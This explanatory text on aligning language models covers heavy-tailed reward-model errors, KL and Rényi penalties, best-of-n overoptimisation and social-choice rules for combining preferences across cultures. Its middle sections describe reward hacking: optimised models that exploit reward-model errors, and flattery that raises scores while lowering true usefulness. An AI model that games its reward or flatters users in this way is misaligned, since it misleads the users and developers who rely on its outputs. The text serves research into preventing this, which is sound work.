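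The result of quadratic voting depends on whether every voter gets the same number of tokens or buys them with real money, a distinction made in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020). With equal tokens, quadratic voting closely resembles variance normalisation, because everyone's squared votes add up to the same budget. If everybody gets 100 tokens for 100 features, a person who cares equally about all of them can cast one vote on each. The person at −5,000 can spend all 100 tokens on calorie counts and cast ten votes, but the 999 people in favour would still win easily.

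If votes cost real money, that person could buy enough to win, but only if they could afford it. A rich person with a mild objection might buy just as many, because the same payment is a smaller sacrifice for them.

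## What happens when errors in the learned reward have heavy tails?

If errors in the learned reward have heavy tails, training can push a system's average reward extremely high without making it more useful. A KL penalty may not prevent this, because a system can stay close to its starting model and still occasionally produce an output that the reward model vastly overrates. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to output quality, optimisation does improve the system. The reward models researchers have measured mostly look light-tailed, but their errors are probably related to output quality, so they can still fail.

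These tails describe differences between outputs, not differences in how strongly people care.

### Why high scores contain large errors

We can write the learned reward of an output as

U = V + X,

where V is its true utility and X is the reward model's error. True utility here means whatever the developers want the reward to measure, such as average utility. Suppose V and X are independent, and each has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs that score 4 then have an average utility of 2 and an average error of 2. The errors average zero over all outputs, but anyone who selects high scores also selects positive errors.

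Training also changes which outputs the system produces. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model may be accurate on the outputs in its training data but inaccurate on those of the optimised system. Developers use the KL penalty to limit how much the outputs change.

### What the KL penalty measures

Let Q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives output y, and P(y) the probability that the trained system gives it. The KL divergence is

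Σ P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)),

added up over all possible outputs. Suppose the starting model gives gentle and blunt answers equally often, and training raises the share of gentle answers to 60%. The KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

Each logarithm is multiplied by the new probability, so making an output a billion times as likely adds little to the total if the output is still rare. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻², for any t above 1. One output in a trillion then has an error above one million. If training raises the total probability of these outputs to 0.001 and slightly lowers the probability of everything else, the KL divergence is

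0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.02.

That is the same as for the modest shift towards gentle answers, but the expected error, and with it the expected reward, rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Training could achieve the same gain with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 by giving errors above one billion a probability of one in a million. Therefore, no limit on KL divergence, however strict, limits the expected reward.

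If the errors instead follow a standard normal distribution, raising their average by m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2, so a divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of at most 0.2.

### The 2024 theorems

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves six theorems about this contrast. The last two replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold.

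| Theorem | Type of optimisation | Tails | Must error be independent of utility? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | KL divergence close to zero | Heavy-tailed reward | No | Some systems have an average reward as high as one likes |
| 2 | Limited KL divergence | Any light-tailed quantity | No | Its average can rise only by a limited amount |
| 4 | KL penalty with λ shrinking to zero | Light-tailed error and utility | Yes | Average utility grows without limit |
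| 5 | Rising threshold | Heavy-tailed error, with much lighter-tailed utility | Yes | Average utility returns to its starting value |
| 6 | Rising threshold | Error with tails thinner than exponential | Yes | Average utility grows without limit |

Theorems 4 and 6 also assume that utility has no upper limit. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, which generate one word or word fragment at a time.

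When the KL divergence is close to zero and utility has light tails, Theorem 2 applies to utility itself, so average utility can't rise much above its starting value. Kwa and colleagues call a huge reward with no gain in utility "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing. In the example above, the system still draws 999 outputs in 1,000 as it did before training.

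Theorem 4 holds because the best system under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since e^(U/λ) equals e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ), independent errors don't weaken the effect of utility. This argument requires tails thinner than exponential. If the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, which still counts as a light tail, no best system exists when λ is 1 or less.

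To illustrate the threshold theorems, suppose an output is equally likely to have a utility of 0 or 3, and its score is its utility plus an error. If the error is standard normal and the output scores 10, a utility of 3 is about 120 billion times as likely as a utility of 0, because an error of 7 is that much more likely than an error of 10. If the error has the t⁻² tail and the output scores 1,000, a utility of 3 is only 0.9% more likely, because errors of 997 and 1,000 are almost equally likely. With the heavy tail, the high score therefore comes almost entirely from error and gives almost no information about utility.

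Theorems 1 and 3 prove only that the bad systems exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result of training depends on how the algorithm searches. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might allow utility to rise too. Training may also never sample an error that occurs in one output in a trillion.

They did show that training can produce large errors when the model can reach them gradually. They trained a small language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5, yet the model filled its answers with "the" and its reward passed one billion. The model could add the word a little more often at each stage, so it didn't have to find an extreme output by luck.

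### Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They studied the scores because the errors can't be observed, and reasoned that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 random sequences looked normal for one reward model and were ambiguous for the other. A search for high-scoring inputs also found nothing extreme enough to cause the problem.

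Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found a similar result with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Their two main examples are partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, each continued 5,000 times. The bulk of the score distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

Samples of this size would usually miss a failure that affects only one output in a million, and small samples can also misrepresent a tail's shape. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the tails of toxicity scores with an index that is 0 for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. Adding noise to a language model seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97 with 2,000 prompts, but with 30,000 prompts the index was 0.91 without noise and 0.92 with it.

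Even those values were misleading, because the scores were probabilities between 0 and 1 and their clustering near 1 distorted the estimates. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the tails looked light. Zhou didn't test reward models, but many reward models also produce bounded scores.

Researchers can also test whether best-of-n, which chooses the highest-scoring of n answers, eventually chooses worse answers as n grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. It happened rarely, and only in code generation.

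They also generated 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics and arithmetic problems. When the reward models scored the answers together with the questions, the share of correct choices didn't clearly decline as the number of candidates grew. When one reward model scored answers to the harder problems without the questions, the share peaked at four candidates and was about six percentage points lower at 256. These tests had checkable answers, so they don't show how reward models behave when people disagree about what is good.

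### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty. They describe tails with the sub-Weibull scale, on which a variable X has parameter θ if, for some constant K,

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−(t/K)^θ).

The tail is like a normal distribution's if θ is 2, exponential if θ is 1, and heavy if θ is below 1.

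In place of KL divergence they use Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

(1/(α − 1)) × log Σ P(y)^α / Q(y)^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large increases in an output's probability. At order 2, raising the share of gentle answers from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.04, about twice the KL figure. Moving 0.001 of the probability onto errors above one million gives 13.8, about 700 times the KL figure.

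The best system also depends on the penalty. Under KL with λ = 1, the probability of an output with a reward of 20 is multiplied by a factor e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the factor for an output with a reward of 10. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, each output's factor is proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and outputs below the threshold are never produced. If the threshold is 0, the first output's factor is only twice the second's.

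Zhang and colleagues prove that if rewards are sub-Weibull, a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. The theorem doesn't cover the t⁻² tail, which is heavier than any sub-Weibull tail, but limiting a Rényi divergence of high enough order still limits the average error. For example, if the order-3 divergence is 0.02, the average error is below 2.6 by Hölder's inequality, compared with 2 in the starting model.

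These guarantees are about the learned reward, however. They prevent an absurdly high average score but don't promise that users will like the outputs.

### Testing the Rényi penalty

To test the penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained a small chatbot with GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group of answers. Because ordinary reward models look light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, but the order of the answers stays the same. They scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

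With the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the chatbot moved further from its starting point, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 they rose and levelled off. The Rényi penalties gave similarly stable results when the researchers instead added random heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. In a separate test, they trained a system to exploit weaknesses in an unaltered reward model, and the rewards the system received had a heavier upper tail under KL than under Rényi. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to a system that has learned to exploit it.

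The comparison may favour Rényi, because the researchers set λ to 1 for both penalties. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence for the same two systems, so the same λ makes the Rényi penalty stronger. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

GRPO also makes the experiment an imperfect test of the theory. If the experiment used GRPO's usual formula with its groups of four answers, no standardised reward could exceed 1.73, however large the original reward was. The power of 8 would then mostly change how the training signal was divided within each group, giving most of it to one extreme answer. The judge was another reward model, so the results don't show what people would have preferred.

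### How fast does the best of n grow?

Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Zhang and colleagues show that the highest of n sub-Weibull rewards grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The table gives the average of the highest reward for four kinds of tail.

| Chance of exceeding t | θ | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of a million |
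|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²) | 2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| exp(−t) | 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.5 | 29 | 97 | 209 |
| t⁻² | None | 18 | 177 | 1,772 |
| *Largest possible KL divergence* | | 3.6 | 8.2 | 12.8 |

Unlike the systems in Theorem 1, best-of-n therefore can't produce an enormous reward at almost no KL divergence. But with a t⁻² tail, the highest reward among the n samples grows in proportion to √n, and almost all of that growth may be error.

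Kwa and colleagues simulated this with up to 65,536 candidates. In most of the simulations, utility varied twice as much as error. When the error was normal, the utility of the chosen candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew. When the error was lognormal or followed a Student's t distribution, whose tails follow a power law, the chosen candidate's utility usually started to fall after 100 to 1,000 candidates.

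Gui and colleagues study the case where utility has an upper limit and the error is independent of utility. With normal errors, the utility of the choice approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, the choice eventually becomes no better than a random one.

The decline can take many candidate answers to appear. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, errors whose tails shrank like t⁻⁶ or slower always caused a decline, but errors with a t⁻³⁰ tail, which is also heavy, caused none. A developer who never generates more than a few hundred answers may not need to worry about tails like t⁻³⁰.

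### Bounded rewards and systematic errors

One remedy is to clip the reward so that it can't grow without limit. In the t⁻² example, if nothing can score above 10, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average by only about 0.3. Even without clipping, language models have a limited output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and their rewards can't have an infinite tail. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but argue that a heavy-tailed distribution is still a good description if the rewards are large enough.

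Clipping removes important differences between outcomes when the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, the reward no longer penalizes a ruinous loss more than a large one.

A bounded reward can also be wrong near its maximum. If a reward model scores confident wrong answers 0.99 and cautious correct ones 0.9, best-of-n will choose a wrong answer whenever the sample contains one. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures how scores between 0 and 1 cluster near the top for each prompt, and uses this to set how cautiously to select.

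Light tails don't solve the problem either if error depends on utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is standard normal. Outputs with a utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the reward model scores all other outputs perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of utility, and none has a heavy tail. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so as the score threshold rises, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to 0. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, best-of-n ends up choosing outputs at whatever level of utility has the most variable errors, which is worse than choosing at random if that level is low.

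*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough formula for when this starts to matter. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal, and the wrong ones have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

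That happens at about 3,000 candidates if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, it happens at about seven candidates.

A developer could try to stop before the decline begins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that as selection gets stronger, a bounded true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Gui and colleagues' theorem is less reassuring, because it allows as many turning points as there are in the curve relating an answer's score rank to its average utility. A developer who sees quality rise up to 100 candidates can't assume it will keep rising up to 1,000.

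In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true reward. Dependence between error and utility probably explains this. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they measured, and light-tailed errors that are independent of utility shouldn't cause true reward to fall. They suggest that outputs with large errors also tend to have features people dislike, though they acknowledge that the reward models in the 2023 study may have had heavier tails.

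Flattery could make optimising the learned reward harmful from the start, even if every distribution is normal. Suppose flattery adds F points of error to an answer's score and lowers the answer's true utility by F/2, so the score rises by F/2. If F is normal with a standard deviation of 3, and everything else about the answer's quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, expected utility falls by about 0.4 points for each extra point of score. A Rényi penalty would slow the damage but wouldn't reverse it, and uncertainty estimates from the reward model would help only if they were high for flattering answers.

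Pooling the judgments of people who disagree can also cause systematic errors, as in the Pell Grant example. The error there is modest and has no heavy tail, but stronger optimisation would make the chatbot leave out the grant more consistently.

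## How can preferences be combined across divided cultures?

When two cultures want different things, the result depends on the rule used to combine their preferences. Rules that count votes or add up utilities usually favour the larger culture, while rules that protect the worst-off tend to produce a compromise. Data can't show which rule is fair. But when a system doesn't have to treat everyone the same way, much of the conflict disappears.

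Suppose culture 1 is 60% of a population and culture 2 is 40%. A developer can choose among three policies (ways for a chatbot to answer). We assume that people within each culture have the same preferences and that both cultures use the same utility scale.

| Policy | Culture 1 (60%) | Culture 2 (40%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

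### What each rule chooses

A has the highest average utility. It also wins by majority vote, beating both B and C by 60% to 40%. If people always choose the policy they prefer, A also has the highest Borda count, with an average win rate of 60%, compared with 50% for C and 40% for B.

Maximin chooses the policy that gives the worst-off culture the highest utility. That is C, because A and B each leave one culture with 0. The Nash product, which multiplies the two cultures' utilities, also chooses C, which scores 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 while A and B score 0. A proportional lottery uses A 60% of the time and B 40%.

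| Rule | Result | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | A | Utilities in the same unit for everyone, and each culture's size |
| Majority vote | A | Which of two policies each person prefers |
| Borda count | A | How often each policy beats the others, and which policies to compare |
| Maximin | C | Utilities with the same unit and zero point for everyone |
| Nash product | C | A meaningful zero point for each culture, but no common unit |
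| Proportional lottery | A 60%, B 40% | Each person's first choice |

The choice of scale for each culture's utilities can change which option wins. If we multiplied culture 2's utilities by three, B would have the highest average utility, at 12. If we instead added 10 to all of culture 2's utilities, average utility would still favour A, but maximin and the Nash product would switch to A, because culture 2 would get 10 from it. Neither change would affect how anyone votes.

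Shirali and colleagues reject maximin and the Nash product because both depend on an arbitrary zero point. A defender of these rules could reply that some zero points are meaningful, such as how well the current chatbot serves each culture. Average utility also involves an arbitrary choice, because it needs a common unit. Shirali and colleagues get that unit from the noise in people's choices.

The main argument for average utility is that it counts a gain equally whoever receives it, and the main objection is that it can leave culture 2 with nothing. Borda count needs only votes and tends to reward broadly acceptable answers, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions the classic complaint that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Borda count can also reward lying. If everyone in culture 2 pretended to prefer C to B, C's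 average win rate would rise to 70%, so C would win and culture 2 would get 5.5 instead of 0.

### Majority rule and Nash learning

That lie wouldn't work under majority vote, because A would still beat both alternatives. Majority vote also avoids comparing utilities between people. But it would choose A even if culture 1 were only 50.1% of the population. And sometimes it has no winner, because different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

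A maximal lottery handles cycles by choosing a policy at random, with probabilities set so that no other policy or lottery beats it more than half the time. If the three majorities in the cycle are equally large, each policy has a one-third chance. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that this suits language models, because the system gives one answer when a majority prefers it to each alternative and varies its answers when no answer does that well. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea by training a system to win at least half its comparisons with any other. In the two-culture example, both methods would always choose A, so they give culture 2 no more than a simple vote would.

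Even divided cultures agree about some answers, and a reward model can get those wrong. Micha and co-authors proved that Bradley–Terry training can contradict a unanimous preference when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. All answers share the same weights, so weights that fit many other comparisons better may get the unanimous one wrong.

A second test requires the model to learn a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a weighted sum can produce one. Bradley–Terry training can fail this test too. Rules that use only the majority's choice on each pair don't fully solve the problem, because every such rule can still contradict a unanimous preference.

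Their alternative, leximax Copeland, considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. From the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it chooses the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills each later place the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data. Satisfying both conditions wouldn't help culture 2, though, since the second requires A to come first.

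### Protecting the worst-off culture

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to language models. It sorts annotators into groups by expectation-maximisation, putting each person in the group whose reward model best explains their choices. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

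In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%. A developer could easily miss the second group's drop, because overall accuracy on test data with the same mix as the training data would be about 69% in both cases.

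They then compared trained chatbots with the starting model. After training on the ten-to-one data with a single reward, the chatbot won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards but 45% by the minority's. After MaxMin training, it won 57.5% by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain gaps of several percentage points. But the single-reward chatbot also did worse than the starting model for the minority in two other pairs of groups.

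In a smaller experiment, one group wanted film reviews to be positive and the other wanted them to be short. MaxMin training satisfied both groups, but a review can easily be both positive and short. In the two-culture example, by contrast, culture 1 has to give up 4.5 units to raise culture 2 from 0 to 5.5.

Many people would accept that sacrifice to avoid leaving 40% of the population with nothing. However, maximin would also choose C if culture 2 were one person in a thousand. Maximin also has a technical weakness when used with the reward models of Chakraborty and colleagues, which are trained with Bradley–Terry. Only differences between scores matter in Bradley–Terry, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't affect the fit but can change which group appears worst off.

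*MPO* (2025) connects maximin to weighted averages, since maximising the lowest reward is the same as maximising a weighted average with the least favourable weights. In the example, C has the highest weighted average whenever culture 1's weight is between 45% and 55%, so maximin gives the same result as treating the two cultures as equally large.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules between these extremes. They combine people's rewards r as

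(1/α) × log(average of e^(αr)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average. A large negative α gives nearly the minimum, and a large positive α nearly the maximum. With α at −0.1, A's score falls from 6 to 4.8 while C's stays at 5.5, so C ranks above A with even mild concern for the worst-off.

Rules based on the minimum can give one person outsized influence. In an example from the same paper, annotators divide their support between two answers. All but one give the first answer 20% and the second 80%, while the last gives them 60% and 40%. The minimum rule takes the lowest support for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales the results to 33% and 67%. If the last annotator instead reports 87% and 13%, the result becomes 60% and 40%, which matches that person's true preference however many others take part.

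Park and colleagues show that charging annotators for the effect of their answers on everyone else would make honesty their best strategy. They suggest a government could do this through taxes, or a company by adjusting annotators' pay. They illustrate their aggregation rules with sample summaries but don't measure whether people prefer the results.

### Answers in proportion to numbers

A proportional lottery gives each culture its favourite some of the time, and a small change in a culture's size changes the result only slightly. But the lottery can be wasteful because it uses only first choices. In the example, the lottery gives culture 1 an expected 6 and culture 2 an expected 4. Choosing A one time in nine and C otherwise would keep culture 1 at 6 and raise culture 2 to about 4.9.

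Pairwise votes don't show how many people rank each policy first, so *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes an approximation to the proportional lottery. Anyone who ranks a policy first will vote for it in every comparison, so the policy's lowest vote share is an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first. In the example, these limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 40% for C. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 43%, 29% and 29%. Culture 1 can then expect 5.9 and culture 2 can expect 4.4. Culture 1 would prefer A, but culture 2 does better with this mixture because A gives it nothing.

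No proportional rule can always choose a policy that beats every other by majority vote. The paper therefore adds a setting that shifts probability towards the policies with the highest limits. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of the time, but gave some people's favourite film no chance of being chosen.

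The results for language models were weaker. When a small model answered questions about favourite colours, the most proportional version gave at least one colour only 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimization. It beat the starting model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization.

### Cultures with few respondents

All these rules need estimates of what each culture wants, and some cultures will have few respondents. A culture's own average is unreliable in a small sample, while the global average ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise. It starts at the global mean and moves towards the culture's own average by the fraction

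between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance / n),

where n is the number of respondents from that culture. Suppose the within-group variance is 4 and the between-group variance is 1. With four respondents, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4/4), or one half. If the global mean is 0 and the four respondents average +3, the estimate is +1.5. The fraction would be 20% with one respondent and 96% with 100.

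If cultures' true means are normally distributed around the global mean, pooling halves the average squared error for cultures with four respondents. It reduces the expected error for about 92% of these cultures, those whose true means are within 1.73 standard deviations of the global mean.

Now suppose that 99 cultures have a true mean of 0 and one has a true mean of +10. The between-group variance is still about 1, so the formula still pulls a culture with four respondents halfway to the global mean. The unusual culture's estimate would be about +5, even though its respondents' average would typically be ten standard errors from the other cultures' true mean. A model that assumes a heavy-tailed distribution of culture means would pull this estimate much less. Recruiting 100 people from the unusual culture would also raise the original formula's estimate to about +9.6.

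Pooling is especially important for maximin, which depends on whichever culture looks worst off. If 100 identical cultures had four respondents each, the lowest average would typically be about 2.5 below the true value by chance. Without pooling, maximin would give priority to the culture with the unluckiest sample, but pooling might hide a culture that really is badly off.

### Weighting the sample

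Population weighting corrects for too many annotators coming from one culture. Suppose the two cultures are the same size, but 600 of 1,000 annotators come from culture 1. Without weights, A wins with an average of 6 to C's 5.5. If each culture 1 annotator gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and each culture 2 annotator gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, A's average falls to 5 and C wins. When training a reward model, developers can multiply the penalty for each comparison by the annotator's weight.

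Large weights make estimates less precise. If 950 annotators came from culture 1 and only 50 from culture 2, and opinions varied equally within each culture, an average that weighted the cultures equally would be only as precise as one from a balanced sample of 190. Survey researchers call the ratio of the actual sample size to the equivalent balanced one, 5.3 here, the design effect. Recruiting another 950 people from culture 1 would raise the equivalent sample only to 195, but recruiting another 50 from culture 2 would raise it to 362. Correlated answers, such as many judgments by one annotator, reduce precision further.

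Weighting can't represent people who are missing from the sample. If all 50 annotators from culture 2 are students who speak English, weighting makes those students count for more but adds no information about their grandparents' preferences. Developers also have to decide which population to represent, such as current users or everyone the system affects. Giving equal weight to each culture rather than each person would choose C even when the cultures make up 60% and 40% of the population.

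### Does everyone need the same policy?

If the chatbot used A for culture 1 and B for culture 2, everyone would get 10, which no single policy can achieve. If it had to guess a person's culture and was right more than 55% of the time, that person could still expect more than the 5.5 they would get from C. But each wrong guess would leave someone with 0, so a cautious developer might still prefer C.

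Shirali and colleagues say that a single policy is essential when the system can't tell what type of user it is serving. They add that it may be better when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Shared decisions also need a single policy. For example, a forum moderation system has to choose, for everyone, whether to remove a post or leave it up.

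Halpern and colleagues describe several alternatives in their work on calibrated ensembles. A system could show a range of answers, which suits open-ended advice and brainstorming. It could let users choose a version, which suits personal assistants. Or it could pick a version at random in proportion to the population, which suits creative work, where variety is valuable. In the two-culture example, showing both A and B would give everyone their favourite, though they would have to read a little more. Picking at random would give the cultures the same 6 and 4 as the proportional lottery.

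*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a suitable system offering k answers can reach a win rate of k/(k + 1), which is two-thirds for two answers and three-quarters for three. Sampling repeatedly from a system trained by Nash learning doesn't reach this rate. In the example, that system would offer A every time, so culture 2 would gain nothing from a second answer.

### Countries are not cultures

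Developers often use countries to stand in for cultures, because they usually know where annotators live and can use census figures for weighting. But people within a country differ a great deal, so a rule that treats countries fairly can still be unfair to a culture. Suppose there are two countries, each with 60% of its people from culture 1 and 40% from culture 2. Both countries then have an average utility of 6 for A, 4 for B and 5.5 for C. Maximin applied to countries chooses A, although A gives nothing to the people in culture 2.

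Separate policies for each country have a similar problem. Suppose the countries are equally large, and culture 1 makes up 80% of the first and 40% of the second. If the first country gets A and the second gets B, average utility is 7, compared with 6 if everyone gets A. But 30% of people still get no utility, because they live in a country where the other culture is the majority.

Country can still be useful information, especially when laws or languages differ. Developers can test whether it is a good proxy for preferences by checking whether it improves predictions of people's choices more than asking a few questions about what they want does. If the questions improve predictions more, the chatbot could ask them and let users change their answers later.
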